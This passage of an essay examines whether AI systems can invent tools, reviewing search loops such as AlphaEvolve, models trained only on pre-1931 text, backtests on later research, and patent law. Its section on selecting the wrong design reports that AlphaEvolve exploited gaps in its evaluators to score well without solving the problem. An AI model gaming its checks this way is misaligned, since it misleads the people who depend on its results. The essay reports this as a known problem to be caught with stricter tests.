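CreativityBench gave models the objects to use and scored one answer at a time. In other experiments, a model writes a design, a program tests it, and the model tries again, thousands of times if necessary. These experiments are the most direct tests so far of the version of the claim that is limited to domains where designs can be tested.

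### How the loop works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a person first supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The person also writes the evaluator, usually a short piece of code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats these steps:

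1. It takes a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the person has provided.
3. A language model replies with edits, written as text: the lines to find and the lines to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, so they can appear in later prompts.

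The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a search that builds only on the best program so far can stop finding improvements.

A good design can be unlikely on any one try. If each proposal has a 1 per cent chance of being good and the proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 is good is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

It matters a lot whether proposals succeed independently of one another. A model might have a 2 per cent chance per proposal on half of all problems and no chance on the rest. Its average would still be 1 per cent, but 300 proposals would solve only about half of the problems. More proposals wouldn't help with the others, because the model never proposes a design that works for them.

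Evaluators also make mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 proposed designs are good, and that an evaluator passes every good design and 1 per cent of the bad ones. It will accept the 100 good designs and 99 of the 9,900 bad ones, so about half of what it accepts will be bad. If good designs were ten times rarer, about ten in every eleven accepted designs would be bad. A second test with the same error rate would remove nearly all of the bad designs that passed the first, but only if the two tests' errors were unrelated. A design that passes because of a flaw in a test will pass again if someone repeats the same test.

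Putting good designs back into the prompt helps when a design needs several changes. If it needs three, each with a 1 per cent chance per proposal, the chance of getting all three at once is one in a million. If the score rises after each change and the system keeps the improved version, it needs about 100 proposals per change, or 300 in total. The search is feasible as long as the next step is never too unlikely, as with the step-success probability in the Diligent Learner scheme.

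Having a model propose tools and a test select them works only if the test gives credit for partial progress. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe using AlphaEvolve to look for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. They scored each arrangement by the distances between the cylinders instead of the number that touched, and the search was faster and more successful. A count of touching cylinders gives no credit for a near miss.

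### Tools for a robot arm

In *VLMgineer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to physical tools, though only in simulation. Their 12 tasks are hard or impossible for a robot arm with an ordinary two-finger gripper. In one, the arm has to pull the middle book out of a row of five without disturbing the others. In another, it has to get a cube out of a pipe, a task inspired by the tool use of New Caledonian crows.

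The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a description of the task, a picture of the scene and the simulator's source code. It wrote each tool in URDF, a text format for describing a robot's parts and how they connect, along with a list of positions for the arm to move through. A simulator then ran each combination of tool and movement and scored it from 0 to 1. For example, when the task was to bring a distant cube closer, the score was based on how much of the distance the cube had covered. Up to five of the best combinations went into the next prompt, with instructions to change one part of a tool or combine parts of two.

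In a task of scooping up small spheres, the early scoops had no cover, and the spheres bounced out. Later designs added rails across the top. In a task of moving a ball across a table, the loop turned an open-ended tool into one whose rim fitted around the ball. This is closer to conceiving a tool than choosing the teapot is, because nobody gave the model a list containing the answer. But scoops and rims are familiar, so these results show a model adapting known kinds of tool to a particular job.

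Gao and colleagues report that VLMgineer's designs had an average normalised score 64.7 per cent higher than designs the same model made from people's descriptions. Only three people supplied those descriptions: a graduate student in robotics, a graduate student who worked on language models, and an undergraduate with no relevant background. They had five minutes per task.

The two sides also had very different numbers of attempts. The model turned each person's description into five tools with ten movement plans each, for 50 attempts in a single round. On most tasks, VLMgineer made 2,000 attempts in each of three rounds, for a total of 6,000, or 120 times as many. If every attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, 50 attempts would produce at least one success about 40 per cent of the time, and 6,000 would almost always produce one. The comparison therefore can't show that the model had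 better ideas than the people.

VLMgineer also beat existing tools by 24.3 per cent on average, but on only four tasks. The existing tools, which included a plain stick and a spatula, came from RLBench, a set of robot tasks. Gao and colleagues note that RLBench's designers chose these tools because people commonly use them, not for the best possible performance. The designers had also chosen them for slightly different tasks.

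The simulated test is easier to pass than a real one in at least one way. The model had to build every tool from rectangular blocks and keep each part to a few grams at most, whether or not that was realistic, because light parts made the arm's movements easier to calculate. A real scoop that light might bend or break. Nobody built the tools, so we don't know how many of the designs that succeeded in simulation would work in reality.

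AlphaEvolve faced a stricter test when Novikov and colleagues asked it to improve an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU, a chip for running AI models. It found a way to remove some unnecessary bits, the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in a forthcoming version. However, software that Google uses later in the design process independently found the same improvement.

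### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

The loop has had most of its success with algorithms. Google DeepMind (2025) traces AlphaEvolve to its 2023 system FunSearch, which it describes as the first demonstration that programs written by a language model could help discover new and provably correct knowledge about an open problem. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. It also found better rules for packing items into bins.

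FunSearch could change only a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of proposals. Its language models were fairly small, were trained only on code, and worked no worse than larger ones. This is good evidence for part of the claim about tools. A model that predicted program text and had little general competence helped produce new mathematics because an evaluator could pick out its rare successes.

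AlphaEvolve is less narrow. It can change hundreds of lines, usually needs only thousands of proposals, and works better with stronger models. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems whose goal is to construct an object with a desired property. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

One of its results is a new way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in textbooks needs 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that needs 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48, which works for complex numbers. That saves only 2 per cent on a single product, but the saving grows with the size of the matrix. A programmer can divide a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, apply the method to the blocks, divide each block in the same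 way, and continue. With ten levels, which is enough for a matrix about a million numbers wide, the new method needs

1 − (48/49)¹⁰ ≈ 19 per cent

fewer multiplications. Novikov and colleagues note that people already knew of methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those can't be applied to blocks in this way.

The researchers gave AlphaEvolve an ordinary program for searching for multiplication methods. Over 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve changed how the program chose its starting point, when it added random noise, and how it scored unfinished solutions. The improved program, rather than AlphaEvolve itself, then found the multiplication method. The evaluator recorded the fewest multiplications each program reached and how many of its random starts reached that number, so a program that became more reliable could advance before it set a record.

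AlphaEvolve has also produced tools that Google uses, including a formula a few lines long that helps decide which machine in a data centre should run each job. The system developed the formula with a simulator based on past workloads, and the researchers checked it on recent workloads that the system hadn't used. Google then deployed it, and Novikov and colleagues say it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. That figure is Google's own, but it was measured after deployment, and there are no such measurements for Gao and colleagues' robot tools.

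Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and published its failures along with its successes. They conclude that it is very good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

Several groups have since built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an open-source one called OpenEvolve to study how many 1s a table of 0s and 1s can contain without certain forbidden patterns. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to code for calculating with encrypted data. A programmer still has to provide expert instructions, a first version of the code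 and an evaluator.

### Models that write tools for models

Language models can also write software tools for one another. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), Tianle Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few examples of a type of problem and had it write a Python function to solve them. They tested the function on further examples with known answers. If it passed, a cheaper model could use it on new problems of the same type. With these functions, the cheaper model did about as well as GPT-4 at a much lower cost.

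Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Generation with Models as Tools and Reinforcement Learning*, use tools that a language model simulates. Their system answers questions that require several facts. For each question, a language model acting as toolmaker describes useful tools, such as a search engine, and specifies what each one takes in and returns. A model acting as solver decides which tools to call. A model acting as the tool then makes up a realistic result from what it already knows.

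After training on examples of this process, a model with seven billion parameters gave exactly the right answer to 29.4 per cent of questions, averaged over four benchmarks. The best systems with real search scored 29.3 per cent. When the researchers removed the tool descriptions, the model's average fell to about 19.5 per cent. They attribute the improvement to the tools, but they had trained the model to answer by calling tools, so removing the descriptions also removed the procedure it had practised. On MuSiQue, one of the benchmarks, the model scored 10.5 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent for a system with real search, perhaps because an imitation search engine can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

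This is conception only in a weak sense. An engineer can build from the description "takes a question, returns web pages" only because engineers already know how to make search engines. Similarly, describing a compass as something that takes a radius and returns a circle leaves out the legs and the hinge.

AlphaEvolve comes closer to making and keeping its own working tools. For many mathematical problems, it writes programs that search for a solution within a fixed time, each starting from the best solution so far. The final result often comes from a series of these programs, with early ones greatly improving a crude solution and later ones making small adjustments.

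### What the model, the search and the person contribute

Novikov and colleagues tested how much AlphaEvolve's parts matter by removing them one at a time. On the matrix problem, results got worse when they used only a small language model, left background information out of the prompt, let the system change only one function, or put the original program in every prompt instead of improved versions. Results on a sphere-packing problem also got worse without the background information or without the improved versions. These tests suggest that the model, the search and the information people supply all matter, but the system's developers ran them, and they cover only two problems.

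In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether such elaborate searches are necessary by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. In the first, called separate sampling here, a model writes many programs independently and the researchers keep the best. In the second, sampling in rounds, the model also receives a random selection of its earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

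Each method had $20 per problem to spend on Gemini 2.5 models. On nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, separate sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sampling in rounds did so on six. These are three of the results, with AlphaEvolve's published figures for reference:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Separate sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
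| Bound in an uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

On the first two problems, the choice of method hardly matters. On the third, AlphaEvolve is far ahead, and its 593 spheres beat the previous record by one. It probably had a much larger budget and more expert information, so we can't tell from the table whether its search made the difference. But Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse on this same packing problem when it couldn't build on improved programs. A sophisticated search may therefore be worth using only on some problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source system, reports that the system's best results depend on its parts working together.

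People made a larger difference on the uncertainty inequality, a result about how concentrated a function and its frequencies can both be. With the standard formulation, every method improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and both simple methods and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482 on the same budget. This second improvement was roughly twenty times as large as the first. It came from changing the formulation, which none of the systems could do because it was fixed before they started.

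Hints in the prompt matter too. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem includes the best known result and suggestions such as putting larger circles near the centre and smaller ones at the edges. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that did little more than state the problem.

Georgiev and colleagues saw an even more striking effect with Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a collection of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. In a grid of q × q points, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about q√q points was possible, without saying how to build one, and it soon found sets of about that size. If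 we ignore constant factors, the number of points left out rises from about 94,000 to about a million for q = 10,201. But a person can give this hint only if somebody has already found such a set or has good reason to think one exists.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. Two experts, Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, also suggested most of the open problems on which Novikov and colleagues report discoveries, and advised on how to formulate them.

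The choice of language model matters more on harder problems. On a simple problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. But it cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much per token, so it was the cheapest way to beat the published result. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Adding some proposals from a cheap model sometimes helped an expensive one, possibly because the two tended to suggest different approaches.

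The model doesn't seem to need to work like a human scientist. The agent in *The Little Scientist* (2026) had to write a hypothesis about what each change to a program would do and why. This made its process look more coherent, but its measured results were worse than a stripped-down loop's. That fits premise 4, that conceiving tools doesn't require reproducing human cognition, although one system is limited evidence.

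These experiments support a qualified form of the tested-domain version. The system can produce a specific design that nobody had thought of, which is conception as defined at the start. But a person has usually decided what the design is for, what form it can take and what counts as an improvement. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) similarly describes mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve as designing the evaluator, interpreting the system's output, and writing the proofs that turn a pattern in the test cases into a theorem.

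### When the test selects the wrong design

A loop like this produces whatever scores well, including results that exploit mistakes in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". In some problems, a function has to be positive everywhere, but a program can check it at only a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited these gaps instead of solving the problem, so the researchers had to write stricter evaluators.

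An evaluator can also select bad designs by chance. Gideoni and colleagues studied systems that design "scaffolds", programs that organise several calls to a language model to answer a question. The systems chose the scaffolds that did best on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, the chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. All of them did worse than a simple scaffold designed by a person, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. That scaffold's accuracy also fell, but by only about 5 points, so the 2025 problems were probably harder, but this doesn't explain the whole drop.

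Most of the rest was probably luck. Suppose 50 scaffolds are equally good, and each has a 50 per cent chance of getting any question right. On a test of 100 independent questions, their scores will typically vary by about 5 points either way, and the best of the 50 will score about 61 on average. Choosing that scaffold will look like an 11-point improvement, but on a new test it will score 50 on average, like the others.

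Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising scaffolds on more questions and compared them more carefully. Separate sampling then found a scaffold that did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers. The model could already propose a good design, but the original test couldn't reliably identify it. However, the researchers estimate that reducing the typical error to half a percentage point would make each evaluation more than 20 times as expensive.

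### Where no cheap test exists

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that these systems can do science only in domains that have evaluators. Algorithms, proofs and code are the best cases. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) builds a benchmark from problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions a program can check. Many tools can't be checked this way. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can't take on tasks that need manual experiments, and that only some experiments in the natural sciences can be simulated or automated.

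Suppose a team is designing a pump and needs a week to build and test each proposal. Testing 300 proposals one after another would take nearly six years. If the team had time for only ten prototypes, each proposal would need about a 26 per cent chance of success to give the same 95 per cent chance of at least one good pump. Repeated testing can make up for a weak model when each test is quick, but when tests are slow the model has to propose good designs much more often, and it may need the kind of practical knowledge that inventors seldom write down.

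*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that a shortage of good ideas can limit the cycle of proposing and testing in broader areas of science. Its system, DeepEvolve, searches the research literature for ideas before it writes code, and it improved on the starting algorithms more than evolution alone did. It still needs an evaluator at the end, because many published ideas won't work on a new problem.

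Another response is to have a language model judge the designs. AlphaEvolve can do this for qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, but its developers say they haven't optimised it for judging ideas. If a judge passed every good pump and 20 per cent of the bad ones, and 1 per cent of the proposals were good, about 95 per cent of the pumps it accepted would be bad. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the model that proposes the designs. If that model wrongly predicts that a seal will hold under pressure, it is likely to propose a pump that depends on the seal, and a judge trained on the same text may well approve it.

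## Models trained only on old text, tested on later inventions

When a current model proposes a good tool, it may only be reproducing one described in its training text. This problem, called contamination, is usually hard to detect, although it was easy to detect in the models that cited published papers on blickets. A historical-cutoff model, which is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date, avoids most of this problem because its training text shouldn't describe later inventions. Researchers can ask it for a later invention that they already know works.

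Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a well-known version of this test. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as artificial general intelligence. The claim about tools requires much less, since most tools are easier to conceive than general relativity. But a proposed law of gravity could be checked against evidence available in 1911, because astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law could explain.

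### What talkie has done so far

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. When its developers released it in April 2026, it was the largest historical-cutoff model they knew of.

The researchers first measured how surprising later events were to the model. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated the model's loss on each, as in training, but averaged over bytes (roughly, characters) instead of tokens. For example, if the model assigns a 100-byte description a total probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

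This suggests that the cutoff mostly worked, but the test is only distantly related to invention. Some of the surprise probably comes from new vocabulary rather than new events. A description also already contains the idea, so a model could assign a fairly high probability to a sentence about tracing a circle round a teapot and still never suggest doing it.

A second experiment tested whether talkie could learn to program, although its training text comes from before digital computers. The researchers put a few working Python functions in the prompt and gave the models 100 tries at each new problem. Models trained on old text improved slowly with size, but did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. The old-text models' correct answers were all single lines or small changes to an example. For the best one, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting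 each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that mostly copied the example and occasionally changed a character could also find the answer within 100 tries. The problem also included the function's name and description, so the model had to write a tool that somebody else had conceived.

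The researchers propose a more direct test of whether such models can arrive at inventions made after their cutoff. Their examples include Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the process behind the photocopier. These tests would differ considerably in difficulty. People had been building experimental helicopters for decades before 1931, so talkie's training text probably describes them, whereas inventing xerography required combining effects that had nothing to do with copying.

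In April, Levine and colleagues were training a larger model, about as capable as GPT-3, and hoped to release it in the summer. It isn't clear whether they have released it. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark from September, still tested the 13-billion-parameter version. There don't seem to be any published results from the patent test.

### GPT-1900 and the physics of 1905

Michael Hla has tried something closer to Hassabis's test with GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1900. He gave it observations from the experiments that later led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. Its responses included statements that light consists of definite quantities of energy and that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. The first resembles Einstein's 1905 account of light, and the second resembles the idea from which he began work on general relativity in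 1907. Hla considers the model too small to reason meaningfully.

Other measurements support him. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base version of GPT-1900 scored 23.9 per cent on the harder of two sets of school science questions, where guessing among four options would score about 25. It would be odd if a model at that level had worked out the nature of light.

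Leaked text from only a few years after the cutoff would also matter a great deal here, because Max Planck proposed at the end of 1900 that matter gives off energy in fixed amounts. A single later article about Planck could supply most of the sentence about light. Hla (username mhla) notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard GPT-1900 includes some text from after 1900. He therefore also trained a version on pre-1900 text alone, then trained it further on physics texts he had filtered for anachronisms. The sentence about light would be much less impressive from a sister model with a cutoff of 1905, which he describes in *GPT-1905*, because that model has read about Planck's early work.

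Later training can also let in modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues say that Hla taught GPT-1900 to follow instructions by training it on answers that a modern language model had written freely. The version trained only on pre-1900 text also goes through a final stage of reinforcement learning for discovery. If a judge that knew twentieth-century physics gave the scores in that stage, those scores would have pushed the model towards the right theories even if it never saw any text about them.

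The prompt also contains hints. A physicist in 1900 had many unexplained observations and didn't know which ones would turn out to matter. If there were fifty, and three of them pointed to a new theory, there would be 19,600 ways to choose three. Someone who writes a prompt containing only the right three has already made that choice for the model. Similarly, telling AlphaEvolve how small a Nikodym set could be helped it a lot, but somebody had to know that first.

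Scoring may be the hardest part, because models like these write fluently about things absent from their training text. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that a model trained only on classical Chinese explained the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. When asked whether a cat could be emperor, its answer was yes, followed by a discussion of filial piety.

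If a model trained only on old text produces a thousand statements about light, a few may resemble quantum theory by accident, and a reader who knows quantum theory will notice those few and dismiss the rest. Researchers could control for this by scoring the same thousand statements for their resemblance to theories that failed. If the model describes light as vibrations in the ether as readily as packets of energy, it hasn't discovered anything.

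### Keeping the future out

Luo and colleagues took more care than most to prevent leakage. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishing details such as publishers' addresses and editors' credits. They used a modern model to help select the examples that taught TypewriterLM to follow instructions, but every answer could contain only words from a pre-1913 source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

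They then asked several historical-cutoff models about events from before and after each model's cutoff. These are the results for the instruction-following versions, as percentages of events about which a model gave correct information beyond what was in the question:

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
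| talkie | 1930 | 53.3 | 0.9 |

The figures in the last column are low, but so are most of those beside them. TypewriterLM recalled only about a fifth of the events before 1913, though its training text presumably covers most of them. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, the 0.6 per cent of later events it recalled implies that its text covers about 3 per cent of them. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall.

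A model can also contain leaked information that it doesn't use. Levine and colleagues found that talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie answered no when someone asked it whether a second world war was coming. So a wrong answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the information didn't leak, and it might still affect the model's designs.

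Luo and colleagues traced two of their leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the same mistake. The library catalogue sometimes dates a journal by the year the series began, so later volumes of a journal that started before 1913 could pass the filter. This is especially a problem for tests of invention, because long-running scientific and engineering journals are likely to describe new devices.

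### Small models and bad scans

Leakage and hints make a historical-cutoff model look better than it is, but other problems make it look worse. On a test of everyday common sense, talkie scored 49.8 per cent, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with roughly an eighth as many parameters. Modern models are also better at answering questions about talkie's own period. On *Chronologic*'s knowledge questions about the past, two large modern models got 94 and 98 per cent right, while talkie got about a fifth.

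Part of the reason is the quality of the text. Text from 1930 was published on paper, so software has to read scanned pages, and it makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scans reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computing on texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which defeats the purpose of training only on old text. Scanned text also leaves out a patent's drawings, which may hold much of the design if Ferguson was right about engineers.

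A test's wording also affects the score. Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the common-sense questions in the prose of the 1800s, changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54. A test of invention written in modern English could therefore underestimate a model whose training text ends in 1913.

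Levine and colleagues have already built a control that can separate some of these effects. It has the same design as talkie and used the same amount of training computation, but it was trained on the modern web. It did better than talkie on standard tests, and about half of the gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have answered. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. The rest of the gap probably comes from poor scans and differences in subject matter between the two collections of text.

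Even so, talkie tends to describe the past when asked about the future. The Decoder reports that it described 2026 as a world of railways and steamships, with London ten days from New York, though liners were already crossing the Atlantic in less than a week in the 1920s. We'd expect roughly this kind of error from a model that gives the most common answer in its training text, since much of that text was already old in 1930.

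### Current models and research they haven't read

Researchers can avoid relying on small models by testing current models on work published after their training cutoff. This shortens the gap between the cutoff and the test material from decades to months or a few years, but the models are far more capable.

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into a game. The model is given a paper's research question and proposes what to investigate first. A program compares the proposal with the steps taken in the paper. If the proposal is close enough to one of them, the model then proposes a study and receives the real results; otherwise it gets a hint. At the end, the model writes its conclusions, and another model compares them with the paper's.

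None of the models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, explored more than about 35 per cent of the steps on average. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training cutoff than on earlier ones. Cui takes this as evidence that the models' apparent skill comes partly from memory.

Memory is a plausible explanation for the drop, but there are others. A new paper often builds on other new papers, so a neuroscientist who had read nothing for a year would probably do worse too. The sample is small, and the cutoff dates are uncertain because companies don't always disclose them. The game also penalises a good plan that differs from the authors' plan, which is a serious drawback in a test of original thinking. Cui acknowledges that the drop could come from missing facts rather than a limit on how well the models generalise. These models all date from 2025, and newer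 ones may behave differently.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tests whether a system can choose good research questions. The system reads astronomy papers from before a cutoff date and writes questions, which nobody may change afterward. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then judges the questions by comparing them with papers from after the cutoff. The main test used papers about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, with a cutoff at the end of 2020.

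Mao compared four ways of producing questions. In the first, GPT-4.1 read a sample of abstracts and proposed whatever it thought most valuable. In the second, a simple program looked for pairs of abstracts that disagreed about the same object, such as whether a planet's atmosphere contained a particular molecule, and GPT-4.1 only put the disagreement into words. The third used the same disagreements with a fixed template and no language model. The fourth applied a template to papers chosen at random. These are the percentages for 125 questions of each kind:

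| Source of the questions | Later papers took up the question | Later papers answered it | Later papers refuted its premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96 | 15 | 0 |
| Program finds a conflict, model words it | 74 | 39 | 13 |
| Program finds a conflict, template words it | 77 | 25 | 2 |
| Random paper, template | 73 | 11 | 0 |

On its own, the model produced questions about subjects that astronomers later studied, but the questions were vague. Only 5 per cent named a particular object, compared with at least 95 per cent of questions based on conflicts. The model's questions were answered only slightly more often than random ones, and the difference could be due to chance. It did much better when a program had first found the problem for it.

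To see whether GPT-4.1 was relying on memory, Mao repeated the test with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. The 2024 cutoff tested foresight, because the papers used for scoring came out after GPT-4.1's training had ended. Later papers answered 22, 12, 10 and 16 per cent of the questions from the model alone, and 31, 26, 34 and 32 per cent of those in which it put a conflict into words. Neither series shows a clear drop in 2024. This seems to contradict Cui's result because the tasks reward different things. A model that remembers a paper's findings can more easily reproduce the paper's conclusions, but it gains much less when it asks broad questions that memory doesn't make sharper.

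The judging is the weak point of Mao's study. When Mao paired questions with papers retrieved for other questions, the judge still marked 20 per cent of the questions as taken up, compared with 74 per cent for the correct pairings. Two people independently labelled the same 90 cases and agreed on fewer than half, with a kappa of 0.17 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Two of the newest models agreed with each other much more often, with a kappa of 0.60, so checking one model against another would have made the labels look far more reliable than they were. The percentages in the table depend heavily on who is judging. The comparison between the first two rows is firmer, because two other judges also found that questions based on conflicts were answered more often.

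Mao also built a question-finding system that took part in the benchmark, though it isn't in the table because it had only ten questions, too few to rank. The test covered only one model, one style of prompt and one field. A better test is under way, using papers that no current model can have read. On 17 August 2026, Mao published 200 questions that won't be scored until 2031, using papers from 2027 to 2030.

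### What would count as evidence

Xerography shows what a convincing success would look like. Before 1931, scientists had already described materials that conduct electricity better when light falls on them, and powders that stick to charged surfaces. A fair tester would tell the model only that an office needs copies of a typed page quickly and without wet chemicals. A reply that electricity might be used to copy documents would be too vague to count as conception. The reply would have to describe a process that a skilled person could build from, such as charging a plate that loses its charge where light strikes it, projecting the page onto the plate, dusting it with powder, pressing paper against it and melting the powder in place.

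An engineer who had never heard of xerography could then judge whether the design would work, or someone could build it. A judge who knows about xerography may give a design credit for resembling it, or reject a different design that works just as well. The model could make many attempts, as long as the engineer or a physical test determined which one succeeded. If a model with a carefully checked training cutoff succeeded for several inventions, that would be strong evidence for premise 3 and against the broader readings of the Novelty Horizon.

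Failure would be harder to interpret. If talkie couldn't come up with xerography but its modern twin could describe it in detail, we'd know that a network of that size can represent the idea, but not whether a larger one trained on old text could have come up with it. The supply of old text also limits how capable these models can be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind current systems.

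Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, which suggests that the knowledge of the time had put the idea within reach. If models trained on text up to 1875 kept failing at inventions like that, with no improvement as they grew larger, it would count against the claim, especially if they were trained on good scans and questioned in the language of their day. Even then, the models might lack something that Bell and Gray knew from working with wires and batteries and never wrote down.

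## What deployed systems have contributed to real discoveries and tools

Bell and Gray's filings led to years of litigation over who had invented the telephone. Results from today's AI systems raise a similar question, since a person may choose the problem, a model may supply the idea, a program may check it and another person may build it. The claim that a text predictor could take over the invention of tools is mainly about who or what supplies the idea. Patent law has long needed rules for deciding this, because a US patent has to name the inventor.

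### Conception in patent law

In the United States, an inventor is someone who conceived the invention. Courts define conception as forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". This is close to the definition given at the start, but the courts also require that a person of ordinary skill be able to build the invention without extensive research.

In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a federal appeals court applied this definition to the AIDS drug AZT. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of using AZT against HIV, and researchers at the US National Institutes of Health then tested it on human cells. Two makers of generic drugs argued that the government researchers were inventors too. The court disagreed for five of the six patents, because the company's scientists already had the complete idea, even though they didn't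 yet know it would work. Testing an idea therefore doesn't count as conceiving it. Courts also don't treat people as inventors if they only pose a problem or suggest a result without a way to achieve it.

Some inventions aren't conceived before they are made. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), the same court held that scientists hadn't conceived a particular gene until they had isolated it, because before that they couldn't describe its structure. This weakens premise 1, that tools begin as ideas, in fields where only an experiment can reveal what the invention is.

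*Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) held that only a human being can be an inventor under US law. Under its November 2025 guidance, the US patent office treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test for whether a person conceived the invention. This replaced its 2024 guidance, which used a test meant for human co-inventors to decide whether a person had contributed enough.

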